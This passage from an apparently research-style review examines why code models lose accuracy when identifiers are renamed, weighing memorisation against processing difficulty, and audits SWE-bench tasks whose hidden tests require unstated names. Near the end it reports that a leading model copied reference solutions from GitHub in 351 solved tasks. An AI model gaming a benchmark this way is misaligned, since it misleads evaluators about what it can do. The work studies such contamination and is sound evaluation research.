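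A revision counted as correct only if it exactly matched the human programmer's version with the same renaming or restructuring applied. The table covers 464 examples that all five models had revised correctly before the code was renamed or restructured. It shows the percentage of applicable examples that each model then got wrong after each of the two kinds of renaming and three of the structural changes.

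| Change | T5 | LLaMA 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variable names | 16.8 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 15.0 | 11.6 |
| Shuffled variable names | 13.4 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| Add error handling | 11.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 11.8 | 15.6 |
| Store the result before returning it | 33.3 | 31.3 | 11.1 | 20.2 | 19.2 |
| Swap `if`-`else` branches | 33.3 | 45.2 | 20.4 | 40.9 | 30.1 |

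Swapping branches did more harm than either kind of renaming for every model. Shuffled names did more harm than random ones for four of the five models, perhaps because a familiar name on the wrong variable is more misleading than a random string.

Exact matching exaggerates the losses, since a model can make the right change in a slightly different way. The researchers also used a more lenient measure that accepted any revision containing all the required edits. On that measure, the models failed on 4% to 11% of the examples with random names and 5% to 16% of those with shuffled names.

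The way the researchers selected examples also adds to the losses. An example qualified if a model had revised it correctly at least once in ten attempts, so some of those successes were probably lucky. The models might have failed on some of these examples even if the code had not been changed. Rerunning the models on the unchanged code would show how many. This problem affects every row of the table, so it matters less for comparing renaming with restructuring.

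### Is writing more dependent on names than reading?

The largest losses in this section are bigger than those in most output-prediction tests, but they mostly come from tests that renamed library functions or gave built-in functions new meanings. The reading tests in earlier sections mainly changed names that programmers had chosen for their own code. The difference in results may therefore reflect which names changed rather than whether the model was reading or writing code.

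DeepSeek V3 allows a slightly closer comparison, because Le and colleagues also used it in their output-prediction test. With neutral names, it lost 5% of its original score on ClassEval and less than 1% on LiveCodeBench. In the revision test, it lost 11.6% of its correct revisions with random variable names. This larger loss may not mean that revising code depends more on names, because Le and colleagues accepted any correct output and told the model to reason step by step, while the revision test required an exact match and included only examples the model had already got right. A different choice of names could also reverse the comparison, since DeepSeek V3 lost 23% of its ClassEval score with look-alike names.

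A proper comparison of output prediction and code repair would use the same models, programs and new names for both tasks. Each model would predict the output of a working program and repair a faulty version of it, before and after renaming. Repairs would be judged by running tests, since a correct fix may differ from the original code. Repeating both tasks on unchanged code would show how much the results vary without renaming. The two tasks would also need to be about equally hard before renaming.

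## Is memorisation the cause, or are renamed programs harder to process?

Memorisation and the difficulty of processing renamed programs both seem to contribute, but memorisation explains only a small part of the losses in the one output-prediction experiment that tested for it directly. Le and colleagues found that some models return remembered outputs, and that they do so less often when the names are changed. But accuracy barely fell with the names that most reduced these remembered outputs, and fell a lot with names that were hard to tell apart. In a separate experiment on writing specifications, renaming also lowered one model's performance on tasks left out of its extra training.

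### How a name could call up an answer

Name-keyed recall can raise a score only if the program appears in the training data, the model stores part of it, a name in the prompt triggers that memory, and the model uses the memory instead of working out the answer.

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and others showing that memorisation grows with a model's size and with the number of times an example is repeated. Solutions to a well-known contest problem can appear in many repositories, and solutions to a LeetCode problem usually share a function name because the site supplies it.

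Models memorise working code as well as boilerplate. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023) examined models including CodeParrot, which has 1.5 billion parameters and public training data. Of 381 memorised snippets, 277 contained documentation such as licence text, and 239 contained program logic. Models also memorise benchmark code. In *The SWE Bench Illusion*, they reproduced functions from SWE-bench with up to 35% overlap in five-token sequences, compared with up to 18% on other benchmarks.

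A name can only help a model recall a program if it is distinctive. The name `n` occurs in countless programs, but one LiveCodeBench function is called `makeSmallestPalindrome`, which few unrelated programs would use. The rest of the prompt doesn't have to match the training text exactly, since a partial match can be enough for the model to recall a familiar continuation. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) describes a way to test for this by comparing two versions of the model Olmo-3-32B, only one of which had trained on the target code. The researchers prompted both with function signatures, which give a function's name and parameters. They also looked for code that did the same thing as the original but was written differently, which a search for copied text would miss.

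The last step is the hardest to establish for output prediction. The prompt already contains the whole program, so the model gains little from remembering the code. To skip the computation, it has to remember an output, which is possible because contest sites publish sample inputs with their answers. To detect this, researchers need inputs for which the remembered output is wrong.

### Counting remembered outputs

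Le and colleagues had GPT-4o write the new inputs for their test of remembered outputs. The table shows how often three of the models still gave the old output on LiveCodeBench. The last two columns show how many correct answers each model lost on the published inputs, calculated from its scores on what appear to be 147 questions.

| Model | Old outputs, original names | Old outputs, look-alike | Old outputs, misleading | Answers lost, look-alike | Answers lost, misleading |
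|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 2 | 21 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 5 | 3 | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 3 |

GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick showed the strongest signs of recall. Together they gave the old output 22 times with the original names, 10 times with look-alike names and 5 times with misleading ones. A model can also arrive at the old output through an ordinary slip, such as being off by one, but such coincidences don't explain this decline well. Models made more mistakes after renaming, so accidental matches should have become more common. Familiar names therefore seem to help these two models recall outputs.

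Recall doesn't explain most of the lost accuracy. If recall had been raising the scores, the names that suppressed it most should have lowered accuracy the most. Misleading names removed 11 of GPT-4o's 13 remembered outputs, but the model lost only one correct answer. With look-alike names, it lost only 8 remembered outputs but 21 correct answers. Llama 4 Maverick's results follow the same pattern. DeepSeek V3 lost 11 correct answers with look-alike names, although it never gave a remembered output. On ClassEval, it lost more than 20 points with look-alike names, even though it had given a remembered output only twice with the original names.

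A model can also stop recalling an answer without becoming less accurate, because it may work out the right answer instead. GPT-4o probably did this when the names were misleading.

The test may still understate recall, since it detects a remembered output only when the model repeats it after the input has changed. A model might recall the output for the exact published input and trace the program normally otherwise. Le and colleagues also don't give the number of new inputs, so it is unclear what share 13 represents.

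### Models trained on half of the tasks

Outsiders rarely know which benchmark programs a commercial model has seen, so some researchers infer memorisation from how much a model's performance changes when they alter the input. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) applied this approach to eight open models and 19 benchmarks. It found little sign of memorisation on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections of real faults that researchers often suspect of having leaked into training data. However, performance may also drop because the altered task is harder. A low score is therefore easier to interpret than a high one, since it suggests that neither memorisation nor added difficulty had much effect.

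Bisharat and colleagues controlled what the models saw. They asked models to turn English descriptions into specifications in TLA+, a language engineers use to specify how a system may behave. They gave one copy of each model extra training on half of the 111 test tasks and another copy extra training on the other half, so for every task, one copy had seen the answer three times and the other had not seen it during this training. They then replaced the names with random strings. Their main measure graded each specification's behaviour and ignored its names.

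To separate memory from difficulty, they calculated

extra loss = (original − renamed, for the copy that saw the task) − (original − renamed, for the copy that did not),

averaged over all tasks. If renaming only made the tasks harder, both copies should lose about the same amount and the result should be close to zero. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

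| Model | Gain from seeing a task, original names | Extra loss on seen tasks | Loss on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 7.6 (3.8 to 12.0) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.0 (3.6 to 12.9) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) |

Renaming lowered Qwen's score by about 8.2 points on tasks it had seen and 4.9 on tasks it had not, so more than half of the loss would have occurred without the extra training. Gemma's score fell by 4.9 and 1.3 points, which would make memory the larger part of its loss. But the intervals for the extra loss on seen tasks include zero for both models, so the experiment was too small to measure how much memory affected correctness.

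The probabilities the models assigned to the human-written specifications give clearer evidence of memory. Training on a task raised this probability, and renaming removed about half of the gain. Part of that loss is unsurprising, since a model that has learned the old names will assign new ones a lower probability. But Qwen's gain also shrank by about a quarter on text that renaming left unchanged, such as keywords and operators, as would be expected if names help the model recall the text around them.

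A renamed benchmark can still reward memory, because names were not the only cue. Having already seen a task raised Qwen's score by 7.6 points with the original names and by 4.2 points with the new ones.

Memory may also play a part in the loss on unseen tasks, because the specifications come from public repositories and Qwen may have seen some of them before the extra training. Bisharat and colleagues also trained models on the specification files alone, which is closer to ordinary contamination, but those models did too poorly to show any effect on correctness. The loss on unseen tasks was even larger, at 9.8 points, on the 43 tasks where no answer hit the length limit, so the longer random names did not cause it by making answers too long.

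### What the other explanations predict

Renaming could make a program harder to process in several ways:

- Unusual tokenisation: a common word such as `total` is often a single token, while a string such as `lIlI` may break into fragments that carry little meaning.
- Similar names: the model has to connect each use of a variable with earlier ones, and it may pick the wrong variable if two names look almost the same.
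- Unfamiliar style: the program no longer resembles the code the model trained on, since programmers rarely call a counter `insulin`.
- The pull of a name's meaning: the model follows what the new word suggests instead of what the code does.

These explanations predict different losses for different kinds of name. The predictions in the table are rough. The last two rows give the average losses, in points, for the four models that Le and colleagues tested.

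| | Neutral | Look-alike | Cross-domain | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name-keyed recall | Equal | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Unusual tokenisation | Small | Large | Medium | Small |
| Similar names | Small | Large | None | None |
| Unfamiliar style | Medium | Large | Large | Small |
| Pull of meaning | None | None | Medium | Large |
| Measured on LiveCodeBench | 7.0 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 3.2 |
| Measured on ClassEval | 3.7 | 9.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

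If memorisation caused the losses, all four kinds of renaming should lower scores by about the same amount, because each removes the familiar names that might prompt a stored answer. But Llama 4 Maverick scored 75.5% on LiveCodeBench with misleading names and 56.4% with look-alike ones. Both versions lacked the familiar names, so their absence can't explain the 19-point gap.

The averages put a rough limit on how much recall can explain. On LiveCodeBench, scores fell by 3.2 points with misleading names and by 14.1 points with look-alike names. If losing the familiar names lowers scores by the same amount whatever replaces them, that loss can explain at most 3.2 points, less than a quarter of the drop with look-alike names. Recall may explain even less, because the 3.2 points include any legitimate help the original names gave. The limit would be too low if misleading names also offset part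 of the loss, for example by making the model check the code more carefully.

The most damaging kind of name differed between models. On ClassEval, it was neutral names for GPT-4o and misleading names for Qwen3-Coder. In the other six combinations of model and benchmark, it was look-alike names.

None of the other explanations fits both benchmarks by itself. Similar names can explain the look-alike results, but not why medical terms lowered scores by 9.4 points on LiveCodeBench. Unfamiliar style can explain that drop, but it should then have caused a clear drop on ClassEval too, where scores fell by only 1.8 points. The difference may be partly because medical terms lengthen LiveCodeBench's short names much more than ClassEval's. Some of it could also be chance, because the ClassEval sample is small.

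Look-alike names are both similar to each other and oddly tokenised, so this experiment can't separate the two effects. Names that are only strange may do less harm. When Bisharat and colleagues graded Claude Opus 4.8's specifications by behaviour, the model scored 38.4% with the original names, 35.3% with random strings and 37.7% with meaningful new names, although the last figure covers fewer tasks. This suggests similarity is the bigger problem, but the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and tasks.

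*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes losing familiar names from losing track of variables. The researchers used code from Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from compiled programs and invents names for the variables. In one version, they swapped these names consistently, so every use of a variable still matched its definition. In another, they drew a random name for each use, which broke the links between uses. If a model still recovers the original code from the second version, it can't have done so by following the variables. Look-alike names preserve the links, but a model that confuses `lIlI` with `lIIl` still loses track of the variables.

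### When the meaning of a name misleads

Some studies found that misleading names do more harm than meaningless ones. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B lost 12 points with misleading names and none with uninformative ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* cites an experiment by Wang and others in which misleading or shuffled names hurt models from the CodeBERT family more than random strings did. These are small models, which probably benefit more from relying on names. Meaningless names are also not always confusing. Those in the first study, such as `var_bc5a`, were easier to tell apart than strings like `lIlI`.

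Shen and colleagues tested whether misleading names steer a model towards particular wrong answers. They gave one program the names from another, and the model's answers often moved towards the meaning of the program the names came from. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised what the borrowed names suggested instead of what the code did. The effect persisted when the researchers changed the prompt or trained models further. Names mattered less when a model had to identify a variable's type and could find the answer in nearby code.

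Failing to recall the original program wouldn't by itself lead the model to give answers that fit the borrowed names. The names might remind the model of the program they came from, but a simpler explanation is that it relied on their ordinary meaning.

Renaming may do the most harm when the new names are misleading and the model is also uncertain about names. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* measured how far each new name was in meaning from the original, and how much of a model's uncertainty fell on names as it wrote its answer. Accuracy was 32% when both measures were low, 33% among the fifth of answers with the largest change in meaning, and 36% among the fifth with the most uncertainty about names. Where those two groups overlapped, accuracy was only 21%, but this figure comes from 80 answers and needs confirmation.

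Compared with uninformative names, misleading names raised the models' confidence in wrong answers on 24 tasks and lowered it on 26, so the effect had no consistent direction.

### What models represent about a variable

If models relied only on names, renaming a variable should greatly change their internal representation of it. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* with five models of 2 to 12 billion parameters. They classified variables by role, such as a "gatherer", which accumulates a total, or a "most-wanted holder", which keeps the best value found so far. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a variable's role from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes code).

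Probes scored a variable that had a particular role above one that didn't about 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers gave the variables neutral names in a smaller test, this figure fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 points. A classifier that saw only the name fell from 60% to 49%, no better than guessing. The probes must therefore have used information from the surrounding code. The renaming was mild, however, because the other names and the comments stayed the same.

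Vasson and colleagues also edited programs so that a variable no longer had its original role. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, but still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the old role. The activations reflect the change in behaviour, but not clearly enough for the probes to classify it reliably.

It is also unclear how much the models use this information when they write code. When the researchers altered the models' activations to encourage or suppress a role, the variables' roles often changed, but the code often stopped working. Role changes that left the code correct were not clearly more common than with random alterations. The study is good evidence that models represent more than names, but it doesn't rule out recall, because a model could represent a variable's role correctly and still give a remembered output.

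### Training models to depend less on names

If models depend on names because of how they were trained, different training should help. In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) used obfuscated code in a model's initial training, partly to help it separate the form of code from its meaning. CREAM, described earlier, improved older networks' performance on renamed programs, largely by training them on code without names. Lack of practice therefore seems to explain part of the loss, at least for those networks. But this kind of training could both make new names more familiar and weaken the link between old names and remembered code, so an improvement doesn't show whether unfamiliar names or memorisation caused the loss.

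In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) instead changed the model's design so that its answers provably don't depend on the names of interchangeable symbols. Their model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

The network makes one copy of the input for each such symbol. If the symbols are `a`, `b` and `c`, the first copy marks every `a` as the symbol of interest and replaces `b` and `c` with the same placeholder. The second copy does this for `b`, and the third for `c`. The network processes every copy with the same weights and shares information between them by averaging. Renaming the symbols only changes the order of the copies, which doesn't affect an average, so the network gives the same answer with the new names in place of the old.

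An ordinary transformer learns a separate set of numbers for each token. Işık and Li argue that this builds in a dependence on names that prompting and more varied training can't remove by themselves. If so, even a model that had memorised no programs could be sensitive to names. Part of their case is weak, because the drop of up to 70% they cite from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska came from loop unrolling, not renaming.

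Their network outperformed GPT-5.2 on a temporal-logic task, but they tested it only on logic and copying, not on code. The design also removes recall, odd tokenisation and misleading meanings all at once, so we can't tell from its success which of these matters most in an ordinary model. It would also be at a disadvantage in summarising code, because it discards the information that names give about a program's purpose.

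### How much each explanation accounts for

Which cause matters more probably depends on the model and on how it has to answer. When large models trace a program step by step, trouble keeping similar names apart is the best explanation for the largest losses, and recall probably accounts for a few points at most. For small models, the meaning of a misleading name can matter more. Odd tokenisation and unfamiliar style probably add to the difficulty, but no experiment has isolated their effects well enough to show how much.

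Recall could matter more when a model has to answer at once. In an experiment that required immediate answers, the three strongest models Lam and colleagues tested lost about a quarter of their correct LiveCodeBench answers after renaming. Repeating the experiment with new inputs would help show whether the models were remembering outputs or guessing from the functions' names. A sensible guess should change with the input, whereas a remembered output would stay the same.

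## Do repository benchmarks require models to know unstated names?

Some tasks in repository benchmarks require models to know unstated names. In one benchmark, about a quarter of the graded stages have hidden tests that depend on a name or file path that the task doesn't state and a programmer couldn't infer. SWE-bench contains similar tasks. Their tests fail correct fixes that use other names, which favours models that remember the original ones. No published study appears to have measured how much this advantage adds to a leading model's score.

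In this section, the model has to supply a name that is missing from the prompt. The earlier sections covered cases where a familiar name in the prompt might lead a model to recall an answer.

### How a bug report becomes a test

SWE-bench's tasks come from the history of open-source projects. Someone reports a bug or requests a feature in a GitHub issue, and a programmer responds with a pull request, a proposed change to the code. According to a summary in *AIOS* (2024), Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept only those that resolved an issue and added to the project's tests. The selected issues average 195 words, and their fixes average about 33 lines.

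Each pull request's changes to the program become the task's gold patch, and its changes to the tests become the hidden tests. The research group Epoch AI explains that the model gets the repository as it stood before the project accepted the pull request, so it sees neither the patch nor the tests.

The programmer who wrote the new tests only had to check one fix in the same pull request, so the tests can use names that first appear in that fix. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified, but some unfair tests remained.

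### A correct fix that fails on import

Pylint, a Python code checker, includes pyreverse, a program that draws class diagrams. In one Verified task, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what type of value a variable should hold. If the code declares `a: str`, the user wants the diagram to show `a : String`.

The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. One of the hidden test files contains this line:

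```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Suppose a model writes a function that reads type hints correctly, but names it `read_type_hint`. The diagrams now look right, but when Python loads the test file, it can't find `get_annotation`, so it reports an import error and runs none of the tests in that file. The model fails the task even though it has fixed the problem in the issue.

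A model can find the name of an existing function by searching the repository. It can't find `get_annotation` this way, because the function didn't exist until the original programmer wrote the fix, so the model has to guess or remember the name.

Under a useful rule from *Relic* (2026), a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If a task asks for a program that reads JSON files, a hidden test can use a JSON file the model has never seen, but it shouldn't require the program to read YAML, a different format. By this rule, the name `get_annotation` is a hidden requirement.

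The pylint test penalises solutions worked out from the issue and the code, and it also rewards recall. A test can have one of these faults without the other. A fair test can reward recall, since a model that remembers the gold patch will pass, but a model that works out its own fix will pass too. If a test requires an unstated name from a private project, it penalises solutions worked out from the issue and the code, but no model can have memorised the name. An unstated name from a public project can cause both faults.

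A simple calculation shows how this can distort a comparison. If writing a correct fix and choosing the required name are independent, then

chance of passing = *s* × *k*,

where *s* is the chance that the model writes a correct fix and *k* is the chance that it uses the required name. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Correct fix (*s*) | Required name (*k*) | Passes, name unstated | Passes, name stated |
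|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% | 60% |

Model A is better at fixing bugs, but Model B scores more than three times as high when the name is unstated. If both models had the same *k*, their scores would fall in the same proportion and Model A would stay ahead. The effect on a ranking therefore depends on how much the models' knowledge of unstated names differs and how many tasks require it.

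### How many tasks depend on unstated details?

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests enforced specific implementation details, as in the pylint task.
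- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. One issue reports that a function in the mathematics library SymPy misses a root, but the tests also cover two other issues that the same pull request fixed.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

These percentages apply only to hard tasks. The 35.5% represents 49 tasks, or about 10% of the benchmark's 500. The true number could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved consistently, and a model can pass an unfair test by guessing or remembering the missing detail.

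In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked every Verified task. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and the hidden tests, and asked whether the tests would accept every correct fix that a competent developer might write without seeing the tests. Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as overspecified only if both models judged that some correct fixes would fail. On tasks already classified as fair or unfair using earlier evidence, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones.

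The method flagged 117 Verified tasks, or 23%, but most of them probably don't depend on names. In one, a Django form crashes when someone enters a very large year, and the test requires the fixed code to return exactly "0-0-0", although returning the submitted values would also stop the crash. The most severe category includes tests that require a new, unstated name and tests that check private functions or other internal details. Both models placed only 39 tasks, about 8% of the benchmark, in it.

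The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for those tasks. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed.

Some of those patches may be wrong, because looser tests can accept bad fixes. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. But the rate was much higher on flagged tasks, which suggests that the original tests had rejected many correct fixes. Counting the newly accepted patches would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each submission. The gap between two submissions could therefore change by up to 5.4 percentage points, enough to reorder close competitors.

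In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) audited *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents take a codebase through a sequence of changes called milestones. An automated tool traced the names, paths and fixed text that each test depends on and checked whether the task supplied them. In 25 of the 98 graded milestones, at least one test depended on a name or path that the task did not state and agents could not infer.

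Ding then compared build units, the parts of a codebase that are compiled together, across 35 published runs. Units whose tests depended on such a name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. When Ding withheld one hidden name from the reference solution, the unit's tests stopped compiling in 126 of 128 cases, so one missing name is usually enough to make working code fail. But missing names may not explain the whole 32-point gap, because the two groups of units could differ in other ways.

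The affected units still passed in 19.4% of runs. Ding's tool may have flagged some of these units by mistake, since about 11% of the dependencies it flagged in an accuracy test were false alarms. In other cases the agents may have guessed the names correctly, and in the rest they could have recalled them. Ding found that the affected tests favour agents that reproduce the original project's names.

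Even so, the leaderboard's overall ranking held when Ding removed the affected tests, although scores within individual repositories shifted. In terms of the formula above, the agents did not differ enough in *k*, on enough tests, to change the order.

The problem also depends on how researchers build a benchmark. Ding examined four other benchmarks and found that a third or more of the tasks were affected in those that used release notes or summaries written by a language model as task descriptions, but almost none were affected in those whose builders had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

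### What models remembered about the fixes

Tests that require unstated names reward recall only if models remember those names. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of the tasks is to add a way to stop a set of Django web forms from creating new records. The hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, but the issue doesn't give that name, and a developer could just as reasonably have chosen `allow_new`.

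GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had a parameter called `edit_only`, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to implement it. Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. This is good evidence that remembering a name can help a model pass a hidden test.

The model could have learned the name from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, so removing SWE-bench's tasks from the training data would not remove this advantage. OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only this task, and it is unclear how many of the other 30 the model solved through recall. It may have guessed some names from the project's usual style.

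OpenAI then tested what three models remembered about Verified tasks. It had GPT-5 question each model and used another model to check that the questions hadn't given too much away. All three reproduced specific material:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the gold patch for a Django login task, including the class, the method and a new condition that ends the login check early if the username or password is missing.
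- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library. It also quoted the four lines of code affected and the comment above them.
- Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and gold patch for another Django task, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

Gemini's answer is the most convincing evidence, because Gemini was given only the task's identifier, and no one could work out a fix from that. Claude's answer is weaker evidence than it appears, because the fix deletes the lines that Claude quoted, so any agent attempting the task could have read them in the repository. Claude had memorised part of Astropy, but its answer contained no code or name that the fix introduced.

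OpenAI chose these three answers as examples and didn't say how often each model gave similar ones. None of them involves an unstated name that a hidden test required. The answers show that models had seen some of the tasks or fixes, which makes name recall possible, but they don't show how often such recall turns a failure into a pass.

*The SWE Bench Illusion* does give rates for a related test, in which the researchers showed models the lines just before each change in a gold patch and asked them to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 31.6% of Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. However, a passage can be short enough to guess, and the researchers did not run this test on newer tasks for comparison.

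### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

The main experiment in *The SWE Bench Illusion* tested whether ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could name a file that needed changing, given the issue and the repository's name but no code or list of files. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the gold patch.

The researchers repeated the test on several comparison sets. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers across the ten models. The last column leaves out issues that contain a file path or an import statement. The averages come from the values in the paper's charts, which differ somewhat from the ranges in its text.

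| Tasks | Number | Average | Lowest and highest model | Average without path clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0 | 60–76 | 58.5 |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5 | 57–71 | 56.8 |
| Newer tasks from SWE-bench's repositories | 217 | 50.0 | 43–59 | 39.0 |
| Tasks from seven other popular repositories | 245 | 50.4 | 46–56 | 37.4 |
| RefactorBench | 39 | 34.2 | 17–51 | 32.7 |
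| C# tasks | 75 | 25.1 | 20–36 | 12.1 |

The researchers infer two kinds of memorisation, one of particular tasks and one that helps models across SWE-bench's repositories. The results don't support the second very well, because on newer tasks the models did no better in SWE-bench's repositories than in other popular ones such as NumPy and pandas. Their advantage was on older tasks, as one would expect if they had seen those issues together with their fixes.

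The simplest explanation other than memorization is that 27% of Verified issues mention the file path, but this can't explain the whole result. o3 still named the right file for 70% of the issues without path clues, and the gap between older and newer tasks was slightly larger on those issues.

A model may also know how a project organises its files. For example, one issue concerns `RidgeClassifierCV`, a tool for fitting linear models in the scikit-learn library. Anyone who knows the library would look in its `linear_model` folder. This is ordinary expertise that the project's developers also have, and it doesn't require remembering the issue or its fix.

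Such expertise should also help with newer tasks, unless the project has changed. Developers move files and add new ones, so a model that learned an older layout would do worse on recent issues even if it had memorised no fixes. Researchers could check this by comparing only tasks whose faulty file had the same path before the model's training ended.

RefactorBench and the C# tasks are poor comparisons. RefactorBench's instructions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for Verified issues, so they give the model much less information. The C# tasks use a different language and different repositories.

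In the real benchmark, an agent can search for the faulty file, so remembering its path saves effort but isn't necessary. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested whether familiar names still help an agent that can search. They replaced a repository's own names and paths, changing `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite`, for example. They also reworded the issue, reordered the code and rewrote the part near the fault. Before grading, they converted the agent's work back to the original names.

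The full disguise lowered Pass@1 on Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points for the four models tested. When the researchers made each change separately, replacing names caused the largest drop. The agents also took more steps with the disguised repositories, and they used more than 80% of the extra steps to explore the code.

The same disguise did not lower Pass@1 on tasks newer than the models, although the agents still had to do more work. If the disguise only made code harder to handle, it should have lowered scores on these tasks too. Memorisation therefore probably caused much of the drop on Verified. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the newer tasks come from a different benchmark and may leave agents more room to search. It also doesn't show whether the models had memorised the fixes or only the layout of well-known projects.

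### SWE-Bench Pro and its repairs

After its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Each Pro task comes with written requirements and a description of the new interfaces the tests will use. This should prevent cases like `get_annotation`, but some requirements remained unstated. Using the same method as for Verified, Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of Pro's 731 public tasks, and 16% fell into the most severe category.

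OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later, in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that leading models had gone from solving 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

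This figure also includes tasks with misleading instructions and tasks whose tests are so weak that incomplete fixes pass, so it doesn't estimate how many tasks depend on unstated names. In one task, the instructions show a line of text that starts with one space, but the hidden tests require two. A model that follows the instructions fails, while one that remembers the original code could pass. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't count the different faults themselves.

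In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. In 141 of these 480 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required behaviour, a name or a file that the instructions didn't mention. They repaired 119 of these, mostly by adding the missing fact, and discarded the other 22.

One repaired task asks for a tool that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires `Sample`, but agents reported `Sample.app`, which was a sensible reading of the instructions. No agent solved the task until the researchers added that the tool should drop `.app`. All five systems they tested then solved it, so the agents had lacked only that arbitrary detail.

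Adding a detail like this can give away too much. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) distinguishes a function's interface (its name, where it belongs and how other code calls it) from its mechanism, or how it works. Stating the interface does not count as leaking the solution, but the model should have to figure out the mechanism. By this standard, the pylint task could fairly include an instruction to put a function called `get_annotation` in `pylint/pyreverse/utils.py`.

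On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because Dan and colleagues also fixed faults in the grading software and removed the tasks they couldn't repair.

The researchers also cut off internet access after finding that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. An agent that can download the original fix doesn't need to remember any unstated names, because the fix contains them all.

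Stating a required name removes both the penalty for honest solutions and the reward for remembering that name, but a model can still remember the rest of the fix. The repositories and fixes in the repaired benchmark are older than the models that Dan and colleagues tested, so the models may have seen them in training, and blocking internet access doesn't erase what they learned. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both mention signs of memorisation in notes to their SWE-Bench Pro scores, in the announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 respectively.

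## How should a fall in score after renaming be measured?

The best way to measure the fall is to compare the model's answer on each program before and after renaming, then find out how many answers would have changed anyway, on a second run or after some other harmless edit. An average score can hide most of the changes that renaming causes, and on a small benchmark, chance alone can lower it by several points.

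### Net change and invariance failure

Suppose a model predicts the output of 100 programs. It gets 80 right with the original names and 78 right with new ones. These invented totals could come from the following answers:

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Write *N* for the number of programs, *B* for the number right before renaming, *L* for the answers lost (right, then wrong) and *G* for the answers gained (wrong, then right). Then

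net change = (*G* − *L*) / *N* = (10 − 12) / 100 = −2 points,

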